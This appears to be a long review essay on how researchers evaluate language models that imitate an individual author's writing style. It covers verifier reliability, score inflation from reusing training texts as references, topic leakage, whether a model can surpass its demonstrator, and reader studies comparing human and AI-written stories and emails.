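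An AUC of 0.76 means that a pair of posts by different bloggers scores higher than a pair by the same blogger about a quarter of the time. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would classify 69% of single-post pairs correctly, compared with 89% of five-post pairs. GPT-4's 81.79% on the student texts is more comparable to an AUC than to these percentages, because GPT-4 also had to rank a text by the right author above a text by someone else.

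The score between one email and one other email is therefore very weak evidence of whether the two sound alike. An evaluator can often find more of the author's old emails, but there is only one output to score when the user asked for one email. LUAR is much better suited to comparing systems, where the evaluator can average over hundreds of outputs.

It also can't be assumed to work everywhere. On pairs of Korean comments, LUAR's AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing.

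### Scoring a model against its own training texts

The Korean figure comes from *SeenRef* (Jung and An, 2026), which examined three published methods for imitating an author from a few texts. All three methods, as far as their papers specify, score the output against the same examples that the system received. Two of them use a separate model for the scoring, but this doesn't help if the system has already seen the reference text. Under one protocol, a system could get the maximum score by copying one of the author's posts.

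To measure the effect, Jung and An took 294 comments from the discussion pages of Korean Wikipedia, each by a different author. They used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to reduce each comment to a list of its points. They then trained an adapter for each author, a small set of extra weights for an 8-billion-parameter model, on up to eight of that author's other comments. The model with the adapter had to reconstruct the original comment from the list. They repeated the experiment with 160 authors from English Wikipedia, using six comments each.

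They also had an adapter trained on a different author write from the same list. This check, which the DITTO benchmark lacks, helps to separate an individual's habits from the style of a group. With the original comment as the reference, the right author's adapter scored higher than the other author's for 70.6% of the Korean comments, so it had learned something specific to that author. But when they first trained one adapter on many authors, further training on a single author brought the wording no closer to the original. Much of the improvement over the untrained model may therefore come from learning how Wikipedia editors talk to each other.

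The main comparison was between reference texts. Jung and An scored each output, and the author's original comment, against a training text and against held-out texts. Their inflation index is

II = [s_t(output) − s_t(original)] − [s_h(output) − s_h(original)]

where s_t is the score against the training text and s_h the average score against held-out texts, usually four. Some reference texts are simply easier to resemble, and subtracting the original's score removes that effect.

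On Jung and An's Korean verifier, the adapter's output scored 0.32 below the original when the reference was a training text, and 0.70 below when the references were held-out texts. The index is therefore −0.32 − (−0.70) = +0.38. Using a training text as the reference cut the apparent distance between the adapter and the author by more than half, although the output was the same. They warn against reading much into the size of these scores, because the verifier's scale is arbitrary. The inflation is about a fifth of the average gap between same-author and different-author pairs.

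The table shows how far the adapter's output scored above or below the author's original. Each verifier has its own scale, so numbers can be compared only within a row. LambdaG is a verifier that models an author's grammar.

| Verifier | Training texts as reference | Held-out texts as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Korean verifier | −0.32 | −0.70 |
| English version of the same verifier | −0.15 | −0.23 |
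| LUAR, on English | +0.022 | +0.004 |
| LambdaG, on Korean | +6.10 | −3.13 |

Scoring against training texts gives its most awkward result on LUAR. The adapter and the author are statistically tied with held-out texts, but the adapter comes out ahead with training texts, which would mean that it writes more like the author than the author does. LambdaG's result changes even more, from the adapter clearly beating the author to clearly losing.

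The inflation mainly benefits systems trained on the reference. Adapters trained on other authors, and the untrained model, gained less than half as much. Models that had the author's texts only in their prompts showed no detectable inflation on LUAR or the English verifier. Using the examples as references would therefore bias a comparison of fine-tuning and prompting towards fine-tuning.

LLM judges' scores also depend on which of the author's texts they read. Three Claude models read three texts by an author, then chose between that author's adapter and another author's. They picked the right adapter in 75.4% of judgements when the three were training texts and 63.4% when they were held-out texts. Guessing would give 50%, so almost half of the adapter's advantage over guessing came from using training texts as the reference. The drop was 15 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 3 points for Gemini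 4 Argon, whose drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why copying doesn't explain it

Memorisation of the training texts does not seem to explain the inflation. Jung and An gave each adapter the list of points for one of its own training comments and checked whether it reproduced at least 100 consecutive characters of the comment. The standard adapters did so in 95.5% of cases. Adapters that went through the training texts only twice did so in 1.7% of cases, yet had the same estimated inflation, +0.38. Each estimate is uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction, so the true values may differ, but the second should have been close to zero if memorisation were the cause.

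Heavy memorisation doesn't guarantee inflation either. Adapters trained on 32 texts reproduced them in 96.2% of cases, but their inflation was +0.13, with an interval that included zero.

Copying in the test outputs can't account for much of the inflation. Only one output shared a run of 40 characters with its training reference. In a version of the test with a single held-out text, masking every run of eight characters that a text shared with its reference lowered the inflation from +0.52 to +0.43. The rest probably comes from habits peculiar to those eight comments, which an author might not repeat in a ninth. Inflation was higher when the output's wording was closer to the training reference, which gives this some support, but the correlation was only 0.2.

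If the adapters were overfitting, stopping their training earlier might help. Jung and An tried this by keeping the version that best predicted two held-out texts. The inflation fell to +0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero, but mostly because the adapters had become much worse at imitating the author. Almost a third of their outputs were empty, endlessly repetitive or cut off at the length limit, compared with 7% before.

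These results also do not prove that the published scores are wrong. Jung and An reran AuthorMix, the only one of the three methods that optimises on its reference texts, and found no more inflation than in its base model. But their version trained for 300 steps instead of 5,000 and covered only ten authors, so it is weak evidence about the original. They also designed a rating task for people but never ran it, so it is unknown whether a reader who knew these authors would notice any of the differences that the verifiers measure.

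### Scoring against the author's own answer

An author's own answer to the same prompt may not be the best reference text, even when it was held out from the model. In *SeenRef*, the Korean verifier gave the adapter's output about the same score against the original comment as it gave the original against itself, although a perfect copy should score clearly higher.

This verifier seems to respond mainly to shared wording when the two texts have the same content. Jung and An replaced parts of the original with text from another author's adapter and found that the score fell as fewer of the original's words remained. Yet a copy with its sentences reordered scored higher than the original. They had trained the verifier to compare different texts by an author, which may explain why it handles near-copies badly. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the original far above the near-copies.

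Students' texts from CMCC show a different problem. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called PerFine on 27 of these texts, which it describes as emails. One model drafts an email with the author's past emails in its prompt. A second model criticises the draft's tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and relevance, and the first model revises it. The baseline, LaMP, leaves out the criticism and revision.

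Maram and colleagues had three LLM judges score the same outputs twice, first against the email the student actually wrote and then against the student's past emails. PerFine's score rose from 0.470 to 0.693 with one judge, from 0.350 to 0.627 with another and from 0.420 to 0.677 with the third. The baseline's scores rose by similar amounts. Changing the reference moved the scores by 0.22 to 0.28, compared with at most 0.06 for changing the system.

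Part of the jump comes from the judges' instructions, which changed along with the reference text. When scoring against the actual email, the judges treated it as "the correct answer" and took off marks for inaccuracies and omissions. When scoring against past emails, they estimated how likely the author was to have written the output and checked that it addressed the request. Suppose a student approved of Denver's marijuana decision, and the model imitated the student's voice perfectly but called the decision a mistake. The output would lose marks under the first set of instructions but might lose none under the second.

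The past emails were probably also the ones in the model's prompt, as past product reviews were in a similar test. That could favour PerFine, which uses a critic's feedback over several rounds to bring the draft closer to those emails. But with past emails as the reference, its lead over the baseline was larger with one judge and smaller with the other two. PerFine ranks first with either reference, but neither 0.47 nor 0.69 can be quoted as its resemblance to the author without saying what the judge compared and how.

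### When shared content passes for shared style

A verifier learns whatever helps it recognise authors, and topic helps a lot. If a Reddit user posts only about fishing, a network can learn to match that user's posts by their mentions of bait. It may then score a model's email about fishing as a good imitation, even if the prose sounds nothing like the user.

The clearest evidence comes from *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well language models imitate 400 authors in four collections of texts: Reuters news articles, emails from the energy company Enron, Reddit posts and blogs. The models received a summary of a real text and five other texts by its author. As a control, some models wrote from the summary alone. One measure was an attribution model, a program that ranks the possible authors of a text.

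When models wrote news articles from the summary alone, the attribution model put the right reporter in its top five 84% to 88% of the time. With 50 reporters to choose from, guessing would give 10%. The models writing the articles had no information about how the reporter wrote, so they could hardly have been imitating the reporter's style. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to content, since reporters cover different subjects. Giving the models five examples of the reporter's work raised the figures only to between 87% and 93%.

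This is bad news for imitation tests that use this collection, whose restriction to company and industry news evidently didn't go far enough.

The Enron results need the same correction. Wang and colleagues trained verifiers to decide whether two texts had the same author, then compared each output with the real email behind its summary. The verifiers accepted about 96% of the emails written with examples of the author's writing, and about 85% of those written without examples, when the models saw only a summary. Most of the 96% therefore doesn't depend on the examples. The examples still helped, roughly doubling the attribution model's success on emails from 28% to about 60%.

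Sometimes the prompt reveals the author's style as well as the subject. Sawant first used the opening sentence of each blog post as the prompt. The model had no other information about the blogger, yet an LLM judge accepted half of the resulting posts as possibly the blogger's own. With a neutral summary as the prompt, the share fell to 22%. Adding examples of the blogger's work improved the imitation when the prompt was a summary, but seemed to make it worse when the prompt was an opening sentence. The news prompts in the DITTO benchmark also consist of a story's opening sentence, so every system there started with a sample of the reporter's prose.

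Evaluators can reduce the problem, but removing it is harder. Jung and An's lists of points still contained 31% of the words in the original comments. On a simple measure of overlapping character sequences, the lists scored 27.91 against the originals, about the same as the adapters' finished comments, which scored 27.87. When Jung and An ignored the words from the lists, the adapters scored higher than the untrained model.

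Another test used only comments for which some other author's training texts were at least as close in topic as the right author's. The right author's adapter kept most of its lead under one measure of topic, but almost none under another, which left only 38 comments. Some of what looks like personal style in these results may therefore still be subject matter.

### How close do models come to ordinary authors?

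Sawant's results suggest that a model's imitation of a blogger is less like that blogger's writing than an unrelated blogger's writing is. Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, wrote 1,000 blog posts in the style of the 50 bloggers. It worked from a summary alone, from five of the blogger's posts, from a written profile of the blogger's style, or from a few posts set beside examples of other bloggers to avoid. With LUAR, the four methods scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against the real blogger, while two unrelated bloggers scored 0.626 against each other.

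An earlier paper, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026), reports the same experiment and figures as *PERSONALBENCH*, so the two count as one piece of evidence. However, the earlier paper says the five-post method included no explicit instruction to imitate the blogger, while the prompt printed in *PERSONALBENCH* includes one. The claim in *PERSONALBENCH* that stronger instructions wouldn't help depends on which description is right.

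A more serious worry is that LUAR, which wasn't trained on machine text, may give such text lower scores whichever author it imitates. Sawant answers that LUAR can distinguish which blogger a machine-written post was meant to imitate, with an AUC of 0.918 when comparing such posts with each other. LUAR therefore detects more than machine origin, but it could still penalize machine text enough to score every output below a stranger's writing.

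The *SeenRef* results make a blanket penalty for machine text a less plausible explanation, because it should have shown up in both experiments. The gap in *SeenRef* was much smaller, with even the untrained model's LUAR score against held-out texts only about 0.01 below the real authors'. The difference in task may explain more of the gap. Jung and An's models wrote a short comment from a detailed list of points, while Sawant's were asked for two or three paragraphs from a one- or two-sentence summary. The real post might be a list of links or a quoted poem, and Sawant acknowledges that this mismatch in format may widen the gap.

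The other measures in Sawant's experiment give quite different answers about the same posts:

- **Function words:** The frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" matched the blogger's about as well as the blogger's own posts did (0.741 to 0.761, against 0.742).
- **Same-author verdicts:** An LLM judge accepted 36% of the posts from the best method as possibly the blogger's, but only 30% of the blogger's real posts.
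- **Style traits:** Posts written from a profile showed 54% of the traits that the judge had listed for the blogger, while the blogger's real posts showed 43%.

The trait result is largely circular. The judge's list and the model's profile both came from a language model that had read the blogger's posts and noted what stood out, so the model was working from something close to the list used to score it. When Sawant had the judge draw up its list again, the new list had little overlap with the first.

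Across the 1,000 posts, the correlations between LUAR, the trait score and the function-word score were all below 0.07. Sawant concludes that the three scores measure different things. That is probably true, but noise would also lower the correlations, since LUAR is unreliable on single posts and the trait score has only six possible values. The disagreement between the averages is stronger evidence for this conclusion.

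Wang and colleagues found a similar conflict. The table shows average results for three models, each given five examples of the author's writing. The style profile is a statistical summary of an author's vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, and GPTZero is a commercial detector of machine text.

| Texts | Accepted by the verifier | Author in the attribution model's top five | Closest to the right author's style profile | Classed as human by GPTZero |
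|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96% | 90% | 60% | 9% |
| Emails | 95% | 69% | 72% | 37% |
| Reddit | 68% | 35% | 72% | 11% |
| Blogs | 19% | 44% | 83% | 9% |

The models did worst on blogs according to the verifier and best according to the style profile. Real blog posts were closest to their own author's profile 82% of the time, so the imitations were as good as the originals on that measure. Wang and colleagues conclude that models cope with structured writing such as news and email but struggle with informal writing. The verifier's scores support this, but outputs written without examples also scored well, so part of the contrast may be about content.

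All of these models are now well behind the best available. Wang and colleagues tested systems from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, and Sawant used compressed open-weight models. The most recent evidence is a smaller comparison in *SeenRef*, in which GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the Korean comments with eight of the author's texts in its prompt. It matched the trained adapters on the Korean verifier and came much closer than they did to the originals in wording and in the word endings that convey much of the tone in Korean. DITTO's advantage over prompting may therefore not hold against current models. But these public comments may have been in Sol's training data, and Jung and An report its scores only against the original comments, where the verifier score depends mainly on shared wording.

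## Can a model write better than its demonstrator, and would the comparison show it?

Tests of resemblance treat the author's own writing as the target, so no model can score higher than the author. Suppose the participant who wrote the *Tenet* email tends to lose track of the point halfway through a long sentence, and a model trained on their emails makes the same jokes in clearer sentences. Many readers would prefer the model's email, but an evaluator measuring resemblance would have to count the clearer sentences as errors because the participant wouldn't have written them.

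It makes sense to ask whether a model writes better than its demonstrator only if "better" refers to quality or satisfaction, because an evaluator measuring either one can rate the demonstrator's writing below the model's.

### A proof that a model can surpass its demonstrator

The claim that DITTO can produce a model better than its demonstrator rests on Lemma 3.1, which Shaikh and colleagues adapted from Brown and colleagues (2020). "Better" here means a higher average reward. The reward r is the same kind of hidden score as in the Bradley-Terry formula, but it reflects one person's preferences instead of a crowd's, so the lemma is about that person's satisfaction.

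It involves three models. The reference model, π_ref, is where training starts. The best model, π\*, has the highest score, J\*, where a model's score is its average reward minus the β penalty for moving away from the reference model. The learned model, π̂, is the one DITTO produces.

The lemma also needs a measure of how far apart two models are. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q). Each text has a probability under p and a probability under q, and the divergence is the average log of the ratio of the first to the second, over texts that p writes. It is 0 for identical models and grows as they become more different.

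If R is the average reward of the demonstrations, the learned model is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator when

J\* − R > β D(π̂‖π\*) − β D(π̂‖π_ref)

The left side is large when the demonstrator leaves much room for improvement, and the right side is small or negative when the learned model ends up close to the best model and far from where it started.

Suppose only two emails are possible, a good one with a reward of 1 and a poor one with a reward of 0. The reference model writes each of them half the time, the demonstrator writes the good one 70% of the time, and β is 0.5. The best model then writes the good email 88% of the time, and J\* is 0.717. If the learned model writes the good email 80% of the time, its divergence is 0.027 from the best model and 0.193 from the reference model. The left side is 0.717 − 0.7 = 0.017, and the right side is 0.5 × (0.027 − 0.193) = −0.083. The condition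 holds, and the learned model beats the demonstrator, with an expected reward of 0.8 compared with 0.7.

The two sides differ by 0.1, which is also the model's lead over the demonstrator. These numbers match because the proof only rearranges the definition of the penalised score. The condition is true exactly when the learned model beats the demonstrator, so the lemma gives no independent reason to expect a win. Anyone who knew the rewards well enough to check the condition could compare the two averages directly.

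The condition also conflicts with the rest of the paper, where Shaikh and colleagues define the expert as the writer with the highest possible average reward. A demonstrator who fitted that definition would write the good email every time, so R would be 1, and no model can average more than 1. The left side of the condition would then be −0.283. The right side is at least −0.283 for every model, so the condition could never hold.

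The lemma is useful only if the demonstrator is fallible, like someone who prefers short emails but writes long ones when tired. Most people are like this. DITTO can start training from such a person's emails because, at first, they only have to be better on average than the model's. But even this weaker assumption stops being true once the model overtakes the demonstrator.

Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that their assumed preferences hold on average but not for every pair. In the example, suppose training continues by pairing the model's emails, 80% of them good, with the demonstrator's, 70% of them good. In 24% of these pairs, training favours the demonstrator's poor email over the model's good one. The demonstrator's email is actually better in only 14%, and the two are equally good in the rest. On balance, these pairs teach the model to write the good email less often, which pulls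 it back towards the demonstrator. Pairs of this type make up most of DITTO's training mixture.

The remaining pairs, which compare DITTO's later outputs with earlier ones, could instead help the model surpass its demonstrator if the outputs really are improving. Brown and colleagues showed in 2019 that a system can do this by learning from demonstrations ranked from worse to better, since it can follow the trend past the best example. But these pairs are a small part of the mixture, and removing them barely lowered DITTO's win rate. That win rate measured similarity, so it couldn't have shown whether the pairs helped the model write better than its demonstrator.

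### A reference text is a single draw

A similarity judge would miss this kind of improvement because it rewards whatever is typical of the author. Suppose an evaluator picks one of a demonstrator's emails at random as the reference text. If the demonstrator writes the good email 70% of the time, a model that always writes the good email will match the reference 70% of the time. If the demonstrator instead writes the poor email 70% of the time, the same model will match only 30% of the time, while a model that always writes the poor email will match 70% of the time.

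The example also shows how a model can score higher than the author on resemblance to the author's own writing. If the first demonstrator wrote a second email, it would match the reference only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The model matches it 70% of the time because it sticks to the typical email, while the demonstrator varies.

Real emails vary in many more ways, but the same principle applies. The *Tenet* email is one of many its author might have written that day. With more time, or after watching the film a fourth time, they might have written something calmer. Another email by the same person would have its own oddities, and a judge comparing it with the first could count these against it. This may partly explain why Sawant's LLM judge accepted the best imitations of a blogger more often than the blogger's real posts.

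Evaluators can reduce this problem by collecting several of the author's answers to the same prompt and measuring how much they differ. An output is a good imitation if it differs from the reference no more than the author's other answers do, but one that is much closer to the average than any of those answers may just be generic. People rarely write several emails to the same friend about the same film, however, so most tests have only one text per prompt.

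### What a 50% win rate against the author means

*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) includes the authors being imitated in its comparison, whereas Shaikh and colleagues left them out of their tournament. Its method, TICL, imitates an author without changing the model's weights. The model starts with some of the author's texts in its prompt and attempts a task for which the author's own text is available. It then compares the two texts and explains in writing how the styles differ. Unless the model considers its attempt comparable to the author's, the attempt and the explanation go into the prompt as an example of what to avoid, and the model moves on to the next task.

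Cho and colleagues took their authors from the same collections of student writing and Reuters news as the DITTO benchmark. Their judge, GPT-4o, read five of an author's training texts and then chose which of two new texts was closer in style. In one set of comparisons, it chose between a model's output and what the author had written for the same prompt. Cho and colleagues take a model win rate of 50% or more in this set to mean that the judge can't distinguish the model's texts from the author's.

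The table shows how often each kind of text beat the author's. The first row comes from the check on the judge's accuracy, which compared the author's text with another person's. For students, the other text was a response to the same prompt, and for reporters, it was the article with the most similar wording.

| Text compared with the author's | Student writing | News |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's text | 3% | 3% |
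| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 2.5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 21% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 31% | 28% |
| DITTO (Mistral) | 25% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, zero-shot | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, few-shot | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 54.5% | 57% |

These figures are much easier to interpret than the tournament's, because the opponent is the same in every row. DITTO does worse on news than on student writing, although its tournament win rate was higher on news. The two studies used different authors and judges, but this result fits the suspicion that DITTO's high tournament score on news reflected weak opponents. DITTO's advantage over prompting also disappears when the prompted model is stronger. In direct comparisons, Claude 3 Sonnet with only examples in its prompt beat DITTO 74% of the time on student writing and 86.5% on news.

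By this judge's standard, the better imitations are far closer to an author's writing than another student's or reporter's work is. Sawant found the reverse using LUAR, with every method's imitations further from a blogger's writing than an unrelated blogger's posts were. Part of the explanation may be that Cho and colleagues drew their reference texts from the training set. TICL repeatedly corrects the model's drafts by comparing them with those texts, and the other student or reporter had no such help. Jung and An detected no inflation in two verifiers' scores from seen references when a model only had the texts in its prompt, but they did not test a method that refines the prompt as TICL does.

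Claude 3 Sonnet with TICL appears to beat the authors, with results of 54.5% and 57%, even though Cho and colleagues call the author's text the "gold output" and an upper bound. If these figures are real, the most likely explanation is that the model's texts were more typical of the five reference texts than the author's next text was. The figures don't show that Claude wrote better essays than the students, because the judge was asked only about style.

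The excess over 50% may also be noise. With three test texts from each of ten authors, each collection has only 30 prompts, and the share of heads in 30 fair coin tosses would differ from 50% by at least 7 points more than a third of the time. Judging several outputs per prompt makes the result for that prompt more reliable but adds no new prompts. So both the 57% and the 43.5% that few-shot prompting achieved on student writing are consistent with a true rate of 50%.

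The average can truly be 50% even when the judge can tell the texts apart every time. This would happen if the judge always picked the model's text for five authors and always picked the author's text for the other five. To rule this out, an evaluator has to look at the results for each author.

### Choosing the authors whom the judge recognises

Cho and colleagues first tested how often the judge could identify each author's real text, then kept the ten authors in each collection whose text it identified most reliably. On student writing, the judge's accuracy was 89.5% for all authors and 96.6% for the chosen ten. If the first figure covers all 21 students, the 11 left out averaged about 83%. The difference was larger on news with similarly worded rivals, where accuracy rose from 80.5% to 96.8%.

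There is a good reason to restrict the test to authors the judge can recognise. If the judge can't recognise an author at all, it has to guess, so every system will score about 50% against that author and even a hopeless imitation will look perfect. The restriction makes it harder for a system to reach 50% just because the judge is guessing, which probably lowers the scores of the weaker systems in the table.

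But it also changes who the results apply to. Cho and colleagues suspect that the judge struggled with some authors because their style varies from text to text. Those authors may also be the hardest to imitate, since seven of their texts give a poor idea of what the eighth will be like. The chosen students and reporters have consistent habits, which a model can pick up from a few examples. Someone who writes jokes to friends and careful paragraphs to a supervisor could be much harder to imitate.

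If the same check both selects the authors and supplies the accuracy figure, that figure will also be slightly too high, because some authors will make the top ten through luck and the judge will do worse on them when tested again. Cho and colleagues could have avoided this by choosing the authors with one set of texts and measuring the judge's accuracy with another. They could also have reported win rates for the remaining authors to show how much the selection mattered.

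### Short stories by people and by ChatGPT

Readers judging quality can prefer a model's text to a person's, and in several recent experiments they did. In *Bot or not* (2026), published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked people to read a short story and rate its quality and how absorbing it was. People wrote three of the six stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three, each on a similar theme to one of the human stories.

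The researchers told half of the participants that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true, so that the effect of the text could be separated from the effect of the label. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), the 1,682 participants rated the AI stories 6% higher on quality and 8% higher on engagement, and believing that the author was human raised the ratings of AI stories by another 3%. If these effects add up, an AI story labelled as AI would still score about 3% higher on quality than a human story labelled as human.

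Appel, Malecki and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers found contemporary stories less absorbing when the label named an AI as the author instead of a person. A comparison that reveals which text is the model's will therefore tend to lower readers' ratings of that text.

Sears and Weisberg's result is strong evidence about these six stories, each of which had around 280 readers, but much weaker evidence about stories in general. More readers make the ratings of the three human stories more precise, but they don't make those stories more representative of what people can write. If people and ChatGPT wrote equally well on average, ChatGPT would still win all three matched pairs by chance one time in eight.

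It matters just as much who the three human writers were, but neither Il Foglio nor The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) identified them when reporting the win. Beating three prize-winning stories would be a very different achievement from beating three by amateurs. Without that information, we can still reasonably conclude that ordinary readers can prefer ChatGPT's fiction to some human fiction, which is more than many people would have guessed.

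In two further experiments, a total of 905 participants read stories of both kinds and guessed who had written each. According to Il Foglio, they were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. If chance is 50%, the 39% suggests that readers relied on a misleading cue. They may have assumed, for instance, that the better story was the human one. Participants who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

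### When the opponents are published authors

Mark Lawrence, a fantasy novelist, ran two informal contests between AI and better-known writers. In the first, in 2023, ChatGPT competed in very short fiction against four authors who had each sold thousands of books, according to Lawrence (2025) in *So ... is AI writing any good?* Two of the three highest-rated pieces were by the AI, although the third-placed piece was barely ahead of two human ones. In the second, in August 2025, Lawrence posted eight fantasy stories of about 350 words each. The human entries were by award-winning authors, but readers preferred the AI's, as PC Gamer reported in *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

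These opponents may not be as strong as they sound compared with three unnamed writers, because an author's reputation is only a rough guide to the quality of one 350-word story. Fantasy novelists usually win awards for books that build a world over hundreds of pages, and a story this short uses few of the same skills. The blog post *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction* makes this objection. It rates only one of the eight stories, a human one, as competently written and calls most of the others "atrocious", including the AI story that won the vote.

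One blogger's opinion doesn't invalidate the vote, but if most of the human entries were poor, the AI's win shows that it can beat good authors on a bad day or in an unfamiliar form. Lawrence's readers also volunteered to take the quiz and compared only eight stories. As with the Villanova study, more human stories would make the result more convincing than more votes would.

### When the opponents are imitators

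Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a model against its demonstrator. They had models write short passages in the style of particular literary authors, and compared these with imitations of the same authors by people with MFA-level training in creative writing. MFA-trained readers and lay readers judged the passages without knowing which were by a model.

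When the models had only examples in their prompts, the trained readers preferred the human passages. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's books, both trained and lay readers preferred the model's passages, lay readers by a wider margin. AI detectors flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Based on a statistical analysis, the researchers attribute the reversal to fine-tuning's removal of detectable habits, such as clichés, that had counted against the prompted passages.

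This is stronger evidence than the short-story experiments, since the human writers had relevant training and the result held across many authors. It also fits what happened when professional writers tried Fabula, a story-writing app from Google DeepMind (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, *Fabula*, 2026). Several writers asked it to imitate playwrights using instructions alone. It failed with Brecht, had some success with Beckett, and with Pinter "nothing even started". The app used a standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had not been fine-tuned on any of these playwrights.

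However, the fine-tuned models beat people who were imitating an author, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can write better than the author whose books it learned from. The brief may also have favoured the model. Mirowski and colleagues point out that writers find imitating someone else's style contrived, because they mostly want to develop their own voice. A trained writer who loses at pastiche might still win if both sides had to write a good story in any style.

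Including the real author's passages in the comparison would test more fairly whether a model can surpass its demonstrator, but it would be hard to do well. Trained readers may recognise a famous author's published work, and a model fine-tuned on that author's complete books may have been trained on the passage its output is compared with. The test would need new, unpublished writing by the author, who would have to agree to be compared with a model imitating them.

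### How effort and the brief change the winner

Most human emails and articles aren't written by exceptional writers, so whether a model can write better depends heavily on how hard the person it's compared with tried. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* compared ten pairs of human and AI texts. Readers saw no difference in quality in six pairs, preferred the AI's text in three and preferred the person's in one. In the three where they preferred the AI's text, the human text was informal, with noticeable typos and unfinished sentences.

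Beating a hurried human answer is a real improvement if a hurried answer is the alternative. It is weak evidence that the model would beat what the same people could have written with ten more minutes and a reason to care. The hurried version may be the right comparison for a workplace email, since few people polish their emails. For an essay or a published article, the model's text should be compared with the author's final draft.

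A person's text can also lose because it was written for a different request. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, participants shared a personal story and then rated how much empathy they felt for another one. When the researchers picked the closest match from a collection of ChatGPT's stories, participants felt less empathy for it than for a human story (3.83 against 4.01). When ChatGPT instead wrote a new story in response to the participant's own, participants felt more empathy for it than for a human story (4.30 against 3.96). The human stories still came from an existing collection, so their writers had not read the participant's story.

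A person asked to reply to the participant might have done just as well. The same difference arises whenever an evaluator compares a model's answer to a detailed prompt with a human text found elsewhere. The model's text will fit the prompt better, and readers may reward the fit rather than the writing. Telling participants who wrote each story also mattered. The responsive ChatGPT stories then averaged 4.02 and the human ones 3.93, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

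In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, 140 journalism students in China and Vietnam rated AI news articles higher than human ones on four of seven measures. The largest lead was for headline relevance, 5.60 against 5.00, with smaller leads for coverage, sentence structure and readability. Ratings did not differ significantly for how accurate the articles seemed or how well they appeared to use sources.

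A good sub-editor could fix most of the problems that lowered the human articles' scores. The AI had no significant lead on the measures that arguably matter more for journalism, and readers can't judge those properly from the text alone. DITTO's invented quotation from a misidentified finance minister would look well sourced to someone who hadn't followed Japanese politics in the 1990s. A blind comparison of articles therefore needs a separate fact-check, because without one a fluent fabrication can beat a clumsy but accurate report.

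### Putting the demonstrator in the contest

The DITTO user study could have tested whether people prefer a model's emails to their own, but the participants never wrote their own emails for the test tasks, so every choice was between two machine-written texts. The study shows which system they liked best, but not whether any of them would have sent DITTO's email instead of one they wrote themselves.

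Adding the missing emails would have been easy, but people recognise an email they wrote an hour ago, and may choose it out of pride or reject it because they are tired of it. Waiting a few weeks before the comparison would help. Asking the intended recipients to choose would also help, although they would judge how well the email worked on them, not whether the sender was happy with it.

The evaluator would also have to decide how much effort to ask of participants. Shaikh and colleagues designed their study around users who want to put in minimal effort, which is realistic for people who hand their emails to a model. Beating a participant's quick first attempt would show that the model is useful to that person. To show that it writes better than the person can, the model would have to beat emails they had taken time over, on enough different tasks that one lucky draft couldn't decide the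 result.

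## Whose preferences should decide which writing is better?

Each of these comparisons also needs a judge, who could be the person who will send the text, a professional writer, a crowd of volunteers or a panel of language models. Their judgments draw on different knowledge. The sender of an email to a landlord knows how last month's argument about the boiler ended, while a novelist wouldn't know that but may notice that the email's second paragraph repeats the first.

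For a private email, the sender's preference should count most, since the sender bears the consequences. An essay or article is for readers who didn't request it, so their preferences matter more than the author's. Most public rankings of AI writing combine several kinds of text, and often several kinds of reader, into a single score.

### The person who will send the text

In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 students and early-career professionals to write emails that most people would dread, such as refusing to do free design work for someone close to them. Each participant first used Gemini's chat window and Gmail, which is roughly what many people already do. They then used PersonaMail, a tool that asks about things like the sender's relationship with the recipient before drafting. Both setups ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

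Participants rated PersonaMail's first drafts 5.81 out of 7 on average, and the drafts from the chat window 4.31. Both used the same model, so much of the gap probably comes from what participants told it. Their chat prompts covered 2.6 considerations on average, while in PersonaMail they used 10.9. A stranger judging one participant's finished email to a roommate about cleaning couldn't have known that the participant wanted to sound friendly without pretending the two were close or being too polite about the points that mattered.

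Requesters can't always explain their aim in advance, though. Another participant, asking a supervisor for a three-month extension to a studentship, toned down the draft's praise for the supervisor's mentoring. They found the change hard to describe, because by "concise" they didn't just mean "shorter". People often recognise the right version only when they see it. This fits the DITTO user study, where participants' own prompts worked slightly worse than examples of their emails.

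The size of the gap is less reliable than its direction. Everyone used the chat window first, because Yao and colleagues worried that PersonaMail's questions would teach participants to write better prompts. This order was sensible, but it gave PersonaMail the benefit of any practice. Participants also knew which tool had written which draft, and could easily guess which one the researchers had built. After editing, the PersonaMail emails averaged 6.94, which with 16 people means fifteen 7s and one 6. The participants had typically just spent nearly 18 minutes on the email, so they were partly rating their own work.

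Nobody asked the recipients what they thought of the emails. Yao and colleagues mention an older finding by Kruger and colleagues that people overestimate how well their tone comes across in email, because they "hear" their own meaning as they write. A sender who rates an email 7 is happy with it, but the roommate who receives it might still take offence.

This kind of evidence also takes a lot of time to collect for how little it covers. Each session took about two hours, and one person's ratings are a poor guide to what anyone else would want to send.

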